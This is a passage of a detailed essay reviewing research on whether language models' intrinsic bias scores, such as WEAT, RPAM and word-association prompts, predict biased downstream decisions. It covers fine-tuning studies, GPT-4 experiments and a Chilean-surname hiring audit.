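The 24 correlations reported for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative. A separate upstream measure of stereotyping did no better, with correlations between −0.32 and 0.10.

With only nineteen models, an observed correlation of 0.2 could plausibly reflect a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The downstream tests also had faults. Some of the Wikipedia sentences about religion were already toxic, which made the continuations toxic too. When the team filtered these out, one correlation rose from −0.42 to 0.11. Raising the setting that controls how random GPT-2's writing is also increased the share of its sentences classed as negative, from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent.

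Many upstream metrics are also incompatible with one another, as Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found in their survey, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. Scores depended heavily on the wording of the test sentence, the words chosen to represent each group, and which of the model's embeddings (the vectors it uses to represent text) the tester used.

BERT gives *He* a probability of 0.615 as the missing first word of "___ is a doctor". That might be bias about doctors, but *He* is also generally more probable than *She*. The *log probability bias score* corrects for this by comparing each pronoun's probability with its probability when the occupation is hidden. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) used this score and a sentence version of WEAT on a BERT model before and after an attempt to remove its gender bias. The WEAT-style score improved drastically but the log probability score got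 worse, so the two can't both be good predictors of the same behaviour.

Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding metrics based on embeddings and testing the downstream task instead.

### Removing bias before the task

Developers often adapt a general model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on examples of that task. If bias passes from the general model to the application, then removing it before fine-tuning should help every application built on that model. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

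In one task, RoBERTa had to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. The researchers used a version of the biographies without pronouns, so the model had only indirect clues to gender, such as the word "mother". Their upstream score, a version of the log probability score, measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each of 28 occupations with *she* or *he*. Their downstream score compared how often the finished program recognised, say, female and male surgeons as surgeons.

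They then subtracted from RoBERTa's word representations the directions that encode gender, at strengths up to 50 times the standard one. This lowered the upstream bias score but hardly changed bias in the application. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised correctly. Across occupations, downstream bias at the highest strength correlated at 0.96 with downstream bias when nothing was removed. A RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training, also showed a very similar pattern (a correlation of 0.93).

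Most of the downstream bias was related to the fine-tuning data. Where an occupation's share of women's biographies was 10 per cent higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5 per cent higher. Lowering the upstream score by as much as the standard treatment did for nurses was associated with a change of only about 0.5 per cent in that ratio. But balancing the number of men and women in the data did not remove the bias. The researchers suggest that these counts are only a rough proxy, since balancing them leaves the wording of the biographies unchanged.

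The second task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. A program doing this can mistakenly flag harmless mentions of groups such as gay or Jewish people. The general model mattered somewhat more in this task. Adding random noise to RoBERTa's word representations, or skipping its general training, modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", didn't shrink.

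The upstream scores did predict downstream bias somewhat. Before any intervention, the two correlated at 0.43 across occupations and at 0.59 across 50 words for social groups, which amounts to about 18 and 35 per cent of the variance. But they went together mostly because the same stereotypes were in both RoBERTa's original training text and the biographies, not because one caused the other. Counting the women in each occupation's biographies would have predicted the downstream bias better.

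Other ways of removing bias may carry over better to new tasks. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trained a model on one task with an explicit penalty for bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without the penalty, and found that the reduction in bias could last. Steed and colleagues think their results fit this finding, because in both cases later training partly overwrites what the model learned earlier.

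### Short tests and long answers

All these tasks end in a label, such as "surgeon" or "toxic", whereas people mostly use chatbots to write. Lum, Anthis and colleagues looked at longer writing in *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (2024), where RUTEd stands for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". They took three standard short-answer measures of bias about gender and occupation and built matching measures for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners.

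The short tests did not significantly correlate with the realistic ones. Someone who used a short test to choose the least biased model would have done no better than chance at finding the one least biased in longer writing. This is more worrying than a failure to predict hate speech detection, because the short tests and the stories were about the same stereotype. The result still doesn't show how a biased bedtime story affects a child.

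### A score that compares words with one another

The strongest evidence on the other side is the Relative Probability Association Metric, or RPAM, which Hodel and colleagues published in July 2026. Caliskan is one of them. RPAM gives a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "These words are associated: sunrise and", and records how probable the model considers each word on a fixed list as the next word. It then rescales those probabilities so that they add up to 1. The formula is the *softmax*, where *z* is the model's raw score for a word:

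*p*(word) = *e*^*z*(word) ÷ the sum of *e*^*z* over every word on the list

Suppose the list has only two words, *happy* and *agony*. The model gives them probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 after "sunrise", and 0.004 and 0.002 after "friend". Subtracting the second probability from the first makes "friend" look five times as pleasant as "sunrise" (0.002 against 0.0004), mostly because both listed words are more probable after "friend". After rescaling each pair to sum to 1, "sunrise" has 0.75 and 0.25 and "friend" has about 0.67 and 0.33, so "sunrise" scores as more pleasant.

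With one of the two sentence templates, RPAM's pleasantness scores for GPT-2 correlated at 0.85 with ratings that American students gave the same words in the 1980s. Without the rescaling, the correlation was 0.02. RPAM also reproduced all ten of the original WEAT associations in each of the three main models.

In the main downstream test, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, rated 399 words from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant). RPAM scores from the same model had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with these ratings, a measure that compares only the order of the words. In two further tests, RPAM agreed fairly well with another Mistral model's judgements of whether film reviews were positive, and very well with those of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for that task.

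These results show that a model's probabilities can predict some of what it writes, but not that RPAM predicts discrimination. Most of the words and reviews had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word as unpleasant doesn't in itself harm anyone. The three main models are also small or old by 2026 standards. The version of GPT-2 tested has 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

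The students' ratings also predicted the chatbot's ratings better than RPAM did, with a correlation of 0.89. A tester with a forty-year-old list of human ratings and no access to the model would therefore have made better predictions than one who measured the model's probabilities. Human ratings won't always be available, but this is a poor result for RPAM's incremental validity. The figures for GPT-2 are also probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose their templates partly by checking which ones matched human ratings on that model.

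### Were the early failures real?

Defenders of upstream metrics can argue that the early studies measured one bias upstream and a different one downstream. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought the pronoun task matched WEAT as closely as possible, since both involve careers. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, disagreed. One of the WEAT tests measures whether an embedding associates maths with men and art with women, while the pronoun task depends on whether it associates doctors with men and secretaries with women, and an embedding could change on one and not the other.

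Katô and Miyao repeated the study with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the application's own test data. For pronouns, the correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard word lists, so mismatched words seem to explain the earlier weak results. For hate speech detection, WEAT's correlations stayed weak even with matched words, between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because the pronoun task, like WEAT, depends on linking one word to another, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

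The high correlations also need careful interpretation, because Katô and Miyao altered each embedding using the same words (and their close neighbours) that they then used to measure it. Moving *doctor* towards *he* raises the WEAT score directly and also makes the program more likely to link the two. The correlations are good evidence that embeddings affect the pronoun task, but weaker evidence that WEAT can rank unaltered embeddings. An embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a noticeably biased program.

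Cao and colleagues had already found some benefit from matching. When they replaced words for pleasantness with words for toxicity, the correlation between one upstream metric and gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But most of the other correlations were still not statistically significant.

Measuring upstream and downstream bias on the same dataset can also overstate how closely they are related. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a metric that had correlated strongly with downstream bias in such a test. When the upstream measurement came from a different dataset about the same kind of bias, it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variance in downstream bias.

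The closest match is in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). It studied models adapted through instructions, without fine-tuning, so no new training data could overwrite the original bias. It compared the probabilities a model gives to two possible answers with the answer it gives to a multiple-choice question, using the same sentences and the same bias score for both. Gender bias correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. This counts against the idea that bias inside a model doesn't matter. But the comparison is close to giving the same test twice, so it looks to me more like evidence of reliability than of predictive validity.

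The studies also calculate their correlations across different things:

| Study | What the correlation compares | Match between the two tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, toxicity and sentiment | up to 19 models | loose | −0.58 to 0.73 |
| Abdullah X, Chilean surnames | 8 models | same surnames, different tasks | 0.20 |
| Steed and colleagues, biographies | 28 occupations in one model | same occupations, different texts | 0.43 |
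| Hodel and colleagues, word ratings | 399 words in one model | same words | 0.73 |
| Katô and Miyao, pronouns | 45 altered embeddings | same words | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Sivakumar and colleagues, gender | 40 occupations in each model | same sentences | 0.94 or more |

A correlation across occupations within one model shows whether the score can predict which stereotypes that model will express. It doesn't show which of two models is more biased overall, which someone choosing between them needs to know. In Sivakumar and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B, the average gap between how often the model chose an occupation for *he* and for *she* fell from 22 per cent to 10 per cent when they phrased the task as a question. The correlation stayed near 1 even though the bias had more than halved, because the pattern across occupations was almost the same.

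Noise is a weaker defence of the bias scores than mismatch. It could account for some of Cao and colleagues' low correlations, because their sample was small and their downstream measures were unstable. It can't explain much of what Steed and colleagues found in the biographies, where the downstream measure was stable and the bias came out almost the same each time they altered and retrained the model.

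Mismatched tests partly explain the early failures, but those failures were still fair evidence that a standard bias score could not replace a test of the application. An upstream score predicts behaviour well when it closely resembles that behaviour, much as the IAT predicted better when the behaviour closely matched the test. This limits the score's value, because a tester who knows the task well enough to match the words to it can usually test the task itself.

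In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) argue that the negative results apply only to scores taken from a model's internals, and that asking a model for word associations in an ordinary prompt may work better. Prompting also works on models such as GPT-4, whose developer does not release the probabilities that RPAM needs.

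## The word association test for chatbots

Bai and colleagues turned the IAT's sorting task into an ordinary prompt, so outsiders can run it even on chatbots whose internal representations are private. They also wrote a second test, in which the model makes decisions about people, to check whether results on the first test predict those decisions.

### The two tests

In the *LLM Word Association Test*, a model gets two names and a shuffled list of words, and must write one of the names after each word. The score depends only on which name the model picks, not on how fast it responds.

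Suppose the names are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven family words and seven career words. The model gives Julia six family words and two career words, which leaves Ben with one family word and five career words. The score adds the family share of Julia's words to the career share of Ben's, then subtracts 1:

score = 6 ÷ 8 + 5 ÷ 6 − 1 = 0.58

A score of 1 is a perfect split along stereotyped lines, 0 is no lean either way, and −1 is a perfect split against the stereotype. (The worked example in the paper divides by the seven words in each set instead, which here gives 0.57. That version is safer, because the first one has no value if the model gives every word to Julia.)

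In the *LLM Relative Decision Test*, the model first writes short profiles of two people and then divides two things between them, such as Julia and Ben's workshops. In another example, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". In a third, it guesses which of two teenagers on a street is holding a weapon and which is holding a harmless object. The score is the share of decisions that go against the marginalised group, so an unbiased model would score about 0.5.

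The model writes the profiles itself, so the two people differ in more than their group. In one answer that Bai and colleagues reproduce, Daniel gets the workshop on "professional" because of his extensive corporate experience, and Julia gets the one on "home" because of her interest in home management, both of which the model made up. The choice is quite sensible given those profiles, and the stereotype came in when the model wrote them. The test therefore doesn't measure a decision gap. A model that invents stereotyped people might still judge real applicants fairly on their own CVs.

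### What the models did

The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The eight models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Meta's Llama 2, all old by 2026 standards. In the main round, the average word score was 0.24. Larger models tended to score higher. GPT-4 scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus 0.41, while the smallest Llama 2 scored 0.03. In one run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

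About 65 per cent of decisions went against the marginalised group. The models refused to decide in about a fifth of cases. Decision bias, unlike the word score, did not rise with model size. The eight models' average word and decision scores correlated at about 0.3, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

### Does the word score predict the decision?

Bai and colleagues treated each of 617 conversations with GPT-4 as if it were a separate person. In each conversation, GPT-4 sorted the words, then wrote the profiles, and then made the decision. The word score and the decision correlated at 0.35, so the score accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance in the decisions. This correlation is close to the 0.37 found in the best-matched IAT studies.

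The paper also reports that each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. The fitted model implies that GPT-4 would make a biased decision about 81 per cent of the time with a word score of 1, and still about 61 per cent of the time with a score of 0, which means it sorted the words perfectly evenly.

A smaller repeat with Llama 3 8B gave almost the same estimate, but it was far less certain because there were only 133 usable answers. Bai and colleagues also found that the word score predicted GPT-4's decisions better than an embedding measure, which had a correlation of 0.19 with those decisions. But the embeddings came from a different OpenAI model, so the comparison wasn't fair.

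An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), mentions the better prediction in its abstract, but the published abstract leaves it out.

The 0.35 correlation is hard to interpret because the two tests are so similar. Both make the model split a pair of opposed concepts between the same kinds of people, and in this analysis both took place in one conversation. A language model continues the text it is given. If that text already contains "management – Ben", and the next question is who should lead the management workshop, the model may pick Ben partly to stay consistent with its own list. The correlation would then show that GPT-4's answers are consistent within a conversation, but it would be weak evidence about conversations without a word list, which are nearly all the conversations people have with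 chatbots.

The published tables allow a check, because in the main round the models took the two tests separately. Here are some of the averages across models:

| Stereotype | Word score | Decisions against the group |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin and unpleasant words | 0.78 | 54% |
| "Black" and unpleasant words | 0.71 | 64% |
| Disability and unpleasant words | 0.63 | 65% |
| Women and family | 0.36 | 74% |
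| Hispanic names | −0.02 | 74% |
| Black people's names | −0.03 | 72% |
| Asian names | −0.03 | 78% |

Across all 21 stereotypes, the correlation between these two sets of averages is about −0.1, and it is also near zero for GPT-4 alone. When GPT-4 took both tests in one conversation, the corresponding correlation was 0.65. Noise can't explain much of the difference, since most of the averages are based on several hundred answers.

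Differences in what the two tests cover probably explain some of the low correlation. For ethnic names, the word test checks whether a model pairs surnames such as Johnson or Miller with pleasant words. The decision test is about jobs, and in the main round it identified people by accent. For example, the model had to decide whether an applicant with a strong African accent or one with a strong English accent should apply for the lower-status job. Leaving out the four tests with ethnic names raises the correlation to about 0.3, although 17 stereotypes are too few to distinguish that from zero.

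The models' decisions were most biased in hiring, where the word association test detected no bias. An auditor who used the test as a first check would have cleared these models on ethnic names and might never have looked at their hiring decisions.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision test mirrors the word test, which may make the decision test less realistic. They also see the similarity as an advantage, because earlier studies had compared badly matched measures, and they conclude that tests closer to the real decision will predict it better. That is probably true, but as with upstream metrics, someone who can match a test that closely can usually test the decision directly.

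### What the word score measures

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that "dark" and "light" have meanings unrelated to people. English speakers talk of dark moods and light hearts, so a model could pair "dark" with "tragic" without any bias about skin colour. This may be why the highest word score in the table occurs alongside nearly even decisions.

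The words "black" and "white" have the same problem. GPT-4 scored almost exactly 1 when the test used them, but about 0 when it used surnames. If both versions measured an attitude to Black people, their scores should be closer. Surnames are a weak signal of race, though, because many White people are also called Johnson.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that the training meant to make models fair can increase this kind of bias by making them less aware of race. When the wording is ambiguous, the model doesn't represent "black" as a race, so its training against racism isn't triggered. If that is right, it explains how a model can pass direct questions and fail the word test. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because a model's response to a prompt it doesn't process as being about race is a poor guide to how it will treat an applicant it recognises as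 Black.

Some scores were also unstable. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names was 0.89 in a pilot in the winter of 2023–24 and about 0 in the main round that spring. Its score for Arab names fell from 0.56 to −1, and two rewordings of the prompt then gave 0.21 and 0.12. A score of exactly −1 on every run looks more like a scoring fault than a real preference. The scores for "black" and "white" hardly changed, so the word test is reliable for some stereotypes and not for others.

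### One person or two

In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote only one profile and answered yes or no to one assignment, such as whether a female student should study science. It said yes 91 per cent of the time for science and 100 per cent for the humanities. On average, it approved 97 per cent of favourable assignments for members of marginalised groups and 93 per cent for other people. It still approved unfavourable assignments more often for members of marginalised groups (85 per cent) than for other people (59 per cent).

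Bai and colleagues conclude that relative decisions reveal more bias than absolute ones. A program that considers applicants one at a time, and can accept all of them, is closer to the yes-or-no version, which found no disadvantage in who gets the good things. Bias is a greater concern when a program assigns unpleasant shifts.

One argument for the relative test is that real selection is often relative too. A firm with one vacancy and two good applicants has to choose between them, and a small bias that never appears in yes-or-no answers could decide who gets the job. Psychologists had also found that comparisons between two people are particularly good at revealing implicit bias, which is why Bai and colleagues used them.

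This persuades me that comparisons are worth testing, but I wouldn't take the size of the result at face value, because a forced choice turns a slight lean into a large effect. If a model favours Ben by 51 to 49 and always gives its likelier answer, Ben gets the management workshop every time. The test can show which way a model leans when it has little other information. To estimate the harm in hiring, we would also need to know how often two applicants are that close, and how much better Julia's record has to be before the model prefers her.

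Jessica, whose blog post discussed the 2024 version, was not surprised that the models failed. Developers train a model on a limited range of inputs, and its better behaviour may not extend to prompts outside that range. There are many such prompts and no agreed way to sample them, so it isn't hard to find some that produce a large effect. Jessica doesn't blame Bai and colleagues in particular, since they started from an existing psychological test. But "GPT-4 is biased in 65 per cent of decisions" would describe only the chosen prompts, and a different set could give a very different number. She also asks how a model compares with the alternative, such as people ranking the same résumés without a model. Bai and colleagues' tests had no human comparison group.

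The post's second difficulty is that we want models to keep some associations. Women in Western countries probably do more yoga than men, and a model without this association would be less accurate. One commenter observed that only about 15 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, so a model asked to describe 100 successful ones could reasonably make 85 of them men. Bai and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their gender tasks by asking who *should* take a class or lead a team, not who usually does. They also don't want every score to be zero, because a model with no associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. That seems right to me, but it leaves no clear level at which a word score becomes a problem.

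### Newer tests without a forced split

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) replaced the word list with decisions. They gave language models *personas*, descriptions of people from different social groups, and had the models make decisions as those people. The models showed little bias when asked about groups directly, but their decisions differed a lot between personas. Most Asian personas stayed away from a protest, citing safety and compliance, while most Black or Native American personas joined it, citing loyalty to their group and resistance to authority.

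A forced split between two people can't explain this result, because each persona decides separately. But the experiment measures how a model portrays people. It doesn't measure how the model treats them, such as whether it would turn down a Black applicant. The portrayals matter if a company or a researcher uses simulated people in place of real ones, because the results would partly reflect stereotypes.

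The *ImplicitBBQ* benchmark (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) replaces names with habits and characteristics, such as "Person A prays namaz" (the Muslim daily prayer) or "Person A has wrinkles". A name can suggest several things at once, and it reveals little about age or wealth. The researchers asked 110 people which group each of 140 candidate cues brought to mind. Sixty cues passed, but none of the cues for race did, so the benchmark doesn't cover race.

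A short story and a question follow the cues. The question might be which of two people has trouble remembering things. In half the cases the story doesn't contain the answer, and the model should choose "unknown". This improves on the Relative Decision Test, where an unbiased model can abstain only by refusing. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the story called someone a Muslim or used the name Mohammed, but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who prays five times a day.

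The benchmark covered 11 models. In the open-weight models, bias on the unanswerable questions was more than six times as high with cues as with explicit labels. Bias with explicit labels is usually low in current models, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Caste produced by far the most bias and gender the least. Showing the models a few examples of good answers cut the bias by 79 per cent, but caste bias was still four times that of any other category.

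Vedula and colleagues' results are good evidence that covert bias can appear even when a tester doesn't force a choice. Their test is also closer to ordinary use, since people often tell a chatbot about their habits without naming their religion. But answering a quiz question about two strangers is still very different from rejecting a loan application, and they didn't check whether the models that did worst on the quiz also made the most biased decisions. A model can have a strong association without it affecting decisions, as happened with Chilean surnames.

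### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call *reasoning* or *thinking*. Apsel and Jones gave the Word Association Test to four families of models with and without it, using the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias:

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
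| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest evidence of a large drop, because it used the same model with thinking switched on or off. The OpenAI comparison used two models, which may differ in other ways. The Llama model has no built-in reasoning, so the researchers told it to think step by step, and this changed nothing. Vedula and colleagues likewise found that such prompting did little to reduce bias on ImplicitBBQ.

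Apsel and Jones then tested words that have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people tend to write about causing damage and restoring peace. Models learn this pattern and pair "restore" with pleasant words. Reasoning did not reduce this association in any of the models, so any effect it has seems specific to social stereotypes. The score fell most for the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, which is widely recognised as harmful, and barely changed for skin tone.

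Apsel and Jones didn't test whether the models discriminate when making decisions, and they acknowledge that the reasoning models may be less biased or may just score lower on this task. The pattern fits the second explanation fairly well. A model that works through the prompt step by step may recognise a famous stereotype and then even out its list. If so, the word test is no longer covert for that model and works like a direct question, which the model has learnt to answer properly. The model might not make the same correction when ranking job applicants, because no single answer looks like a stereotype. But it might correct for bias there too, in which case reasoning would be an easy way to make decisions fairer.

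Until someone tests whether thinking reduces bias in a model's decisions as well as its word score, an auditor shouldn't treat a low score from a reasoning model as evidence of fair decisions. The score also depends on whether thinking is on, which a company can change after the audit. The most helpful experiment would be an easy one in which researchers send Claude the same résumés under different names, with and without thinking, and check whether the decision gap shrinks along with the word score. If the score falls by two thirds but the gap stays the same, what the score measured wasn't driving the decisions.

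## Chilean surnames: strong association, almost no effect on decisions

Abdullah X compared association scores with decision gaps in eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In separate prompts, the models guessed the social status associated with Chilean surnames and scored applicants who had those surnames. Bai and colleagues had calculated their correlation for GPT-4 from prompts that combined the association and decision tasks.

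### Why a surname signals class in Santiago

Chileans inherit a surname from each parent, and rich families have tended to marry one another. *Surname affinity in Santiago, Chile* (Bro and Mendoza, 2023) matched about 3.7 million people on the 2012 electoral register to the average income of the block where they lived, and identified surnames that occur together in families more often than chance would predict. People with surnames in one cluster, which includes Edwards, Zañartu and Subercaseaux, live mostly in the wealthy north-east of the city. Two clusters of surnames from the Mapuche, a native people of Chile, had the lowest average status.

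Chileans are good at judging class from surnames. In *Dime cómo te llamas y te diré quién eres* ("Tell me your name and I'll tell you who you are"), Núñez and Pérez (2007) asked 33 Chilean students to guess people's class background from their surnames alone. Any two students' guesses correlated at 0.53 on average, and the guesses predicted the real backgrounds of the business graduates on the list. Graduates with higher-class surnames earned 20 per cent more than the others. A related study found a gap of about 12 per cent after adjusting for grades, experience and other differences.

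Yet employers don't seem to use surnames when they decide whom to call. In *An Experimental Study About Labor Market Discrimination*, Bravo, Sanhueza and Urzúa (2007) sent more than 11,000 invented CVs in response to newspaper job advertisements in Santiago and found no significant difference in callbacks between upper-class and lower-class surnames. So people, too, can have a strong association without showing a visible gap in a particular decision, although the difference in pay suggests that surnames may matter later.

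### The surnames and the tests

The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. It included the rare surnames because elite surnames also tend to be unusual. A model that associated any rare name with high status would rate elite surnames above common ones even if it had learned nothing about Chilean class, but it would rate the rare surnames just as highly.

In the *forced* association test, a model had to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, and another 100 among types of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points that went to the high-status options. If those options average 80 points for an elite surname and 30 for a common one, the association gap is 50. A second version let the model answer that a surname does not provide enough information to answer.

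For the decision test, Abdullah X generated 192 profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four pieces of relevant evidence, and a fixed formula gave the correct score. In an invented example, an applicant has 80 for grades, 60 for research, 70 for references and 90 for an interview, with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The correct score is 32 + 18 + 14 + 9, or 73, whatever the applicant's name. The models scored every profile three times, once without a name, once with an elite surname and once with a common surname. The decision gap is the difference between the scores with the elite and common surnames.

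### What the models did

The models gave 8,256 usable answers across all the tests. In the table, a positive number means elite surnames did better than common ones.

| Model | Association gap (points) | Decision gap (points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Within the 0.10 margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 | 0.002 | yes |
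| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 | −0.002 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 | −0.049 | not shown |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 | 0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.021 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.095 | not shown |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 | −0.034 | not shown |

The association gap was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. All eight models also rated elite surnames significantly above rare ones, so rarity can't explain the gap. European origin might explain part of it, since many elite Chilean surnames are Basque, English or French, but in Chile such an origin is also part of what makes a surname sound upper-class. Núñez and Pérez found that ancestry accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in the social class their students perceived.

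When allowed to abstain, Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had a large gap on the forced test, abstained every time, as did three other models. The forced test can therefore bring out an association that a model would not otherwise express. But Gemini expressed the association without being forced to, and its decisions still didn't favour elite applicants.

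Five of the eight models passed the equivalence test at the study's margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The two GPT models failed because their estimates were too imprecise, and neither showed any sign of favouring the elite. Llama showed a small preference for the elite, with an uncertainty range from 0.01 to 0.29 points. One such result among eight models could easily be chance, and Llama also had one of the weakest associations.

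A gap of 0.10 standard deviations can matter. If scores follow a bell curve and a firm interviews the top 10 per cent, raising a group's scores by that much increases its interview rate from 10 to about 11.9 per cent. The largest estimate among the five models that passed was 0.031, which would raise the rate to only about 10.5 per cent.

### How much eight models can tell us

Across the eight models, the association gap and the decision gap correlated at 0.201. To find the uncertainty, we can convert *r* to a scale on which its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

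*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)) = 0.204

The standard error of *z* is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models. With eight models it is 1 ÷ √5, or 0.447. The 95 per cent interval for *z* is 0.204 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.67 to 1.08. Converting back to *r* gives an interval of −0.59 to 0.79.

The data are therefore compatible with a strong positive relationship, a fairly strong negative one, or none. With eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in four.

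Even the sign of the correlation depends on whether the score gaps are standardised. The 0.201 comes from raw score points, but the models didn't all use the same scale. Judging from the published figures, Llama's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and GPT-5.4 Mini's about 28. With the standardised gaps in the table, the correlation is about −0.19.

Abdullah X also found a correlation of 0.065 across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames. These combinations aren't independent, because ten come from each model, so the usual 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.28 can't reliably rule out a strong relationship. The decision gaps are also noisy, which would pull any correlation towards zero. If the 192 profiles were spread evenly over the ten pairs, each gap rests on only about 19 profiles.

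The near-zero decision gaps are much better supported than the lack of correlation between association scores and decision gaps. They also partly explain that lack of correlation, because if no model favours elite surnames, the differences between the models' decision gaps are mostly noise, which no score could predict. An auditor can learn from Gemini alone that a high association score doesn't guarantee biased decisions, because Gemini had the strongest association of any model and a decision gap of about a hundredth of a point.

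The direct test was also very cheap. All the accepted answers, including the association tests, cost about three dollars.

### Without the weights, or with the name out of sight

The main decision test left little room for bias because the models had a formula to follow. Gemini's scores differed from the correct ones by only 1.4 points on average, so it was doing little more than arithmetic. The formula can't fully explain the small effect on decisions, though, because Qwen's scores followed it much less closely and its decision gap was still within the margin.

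In a *holistic* version, Abdullah X removed the weights and had the models judge the same evidence as a whole. Mistral then scored elite applicants 0.98 points higher. This difference was significant on its own (*p* = 0.018), but not after correction for the study's many comparisons (*p* = 0.143). On the scale of Mistral's main scores, it would be only about 0.03 standard deviations.

Another version moved the name from the application to the file's metadata, where it might influence a model without being treated as part of the case. No advantage for elite names remained after correction there either. The project page *Do Frontier AI Models Prefer Elite Names?* also describes an earlier exploratory phase with GPT-5.4 Mini, which found no stable effect from names in file names and email details.

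These results are weaker evidence than the main ones, because the study reports equivalence tests only for the main decisions. They suggest that the formula wasn't the only thing preventing bias. But the holistic version still gave the models all the evidence, so it doesn't show what they would do with a name and little else.

The only secondary effects that remained significant after correction were in Qwen, which gave the same applicants lower scores with any kind of surname than without one. This would give a company using Qwen a reason to remove names consistently, but the effect isn't a preference for the elite.

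Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs, try English prompts and test DeepSeek through another provider, but cancelled all three because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore come from single runs on synthetic profiles, in one country and with one kind of signal. The choice of surnames is a more serious limitation, because the common surnames are not specifically lower-class and the study had no group of Mapuche surnames. In Núñez and Pérez's experiment, each indigenous surname lowered a person's perceived class by almost one point out of five, while each Basque surname raised it by only about half a point. The study may therefore have left out the people a biased model would be most likely to rate lower.

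### When evidence crowds out a stereotype

Bai and colleagues found biased decisions where the models had almost nothing to go on except group identity and had to split two roles between two people. The Chilean applicants came with relevant evidence, and the models could give both the same score. A simple statistical model shows why this should matter. Suppose an assessor combines the evidence in a file with the average they expect for the applicant's group:

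estimate = *w* × evidence + (1 − *w*) × expected group average

The weight *w* is 0 when there is no evidence and 1 when the evidence fully determines the score. If the assessor expects elite applicants to average 70 and others 60, judging by surname alone produces a 10-point gap. With fairly good evidence and a *w* of 0.9, the gap between two applicants with identical files shrinks to 1 point. When a formula fixes the correct score, *w* should be 1 and the surname should make no difference.

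Language models may not work like this, but several experiments fit the pattern. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models act as school counsellors and rate students on four-point scales. When the prompt gave only a class label, such as "low-income student", ratings differed from those of an unlabelled student by an average of 0.31 points. When it also gave average grades and attendance, the difference fell to 0.08. Some of the remaining difference is probably noise, because the researchers averaged absolute differences, and random variation alone would make that average positive.

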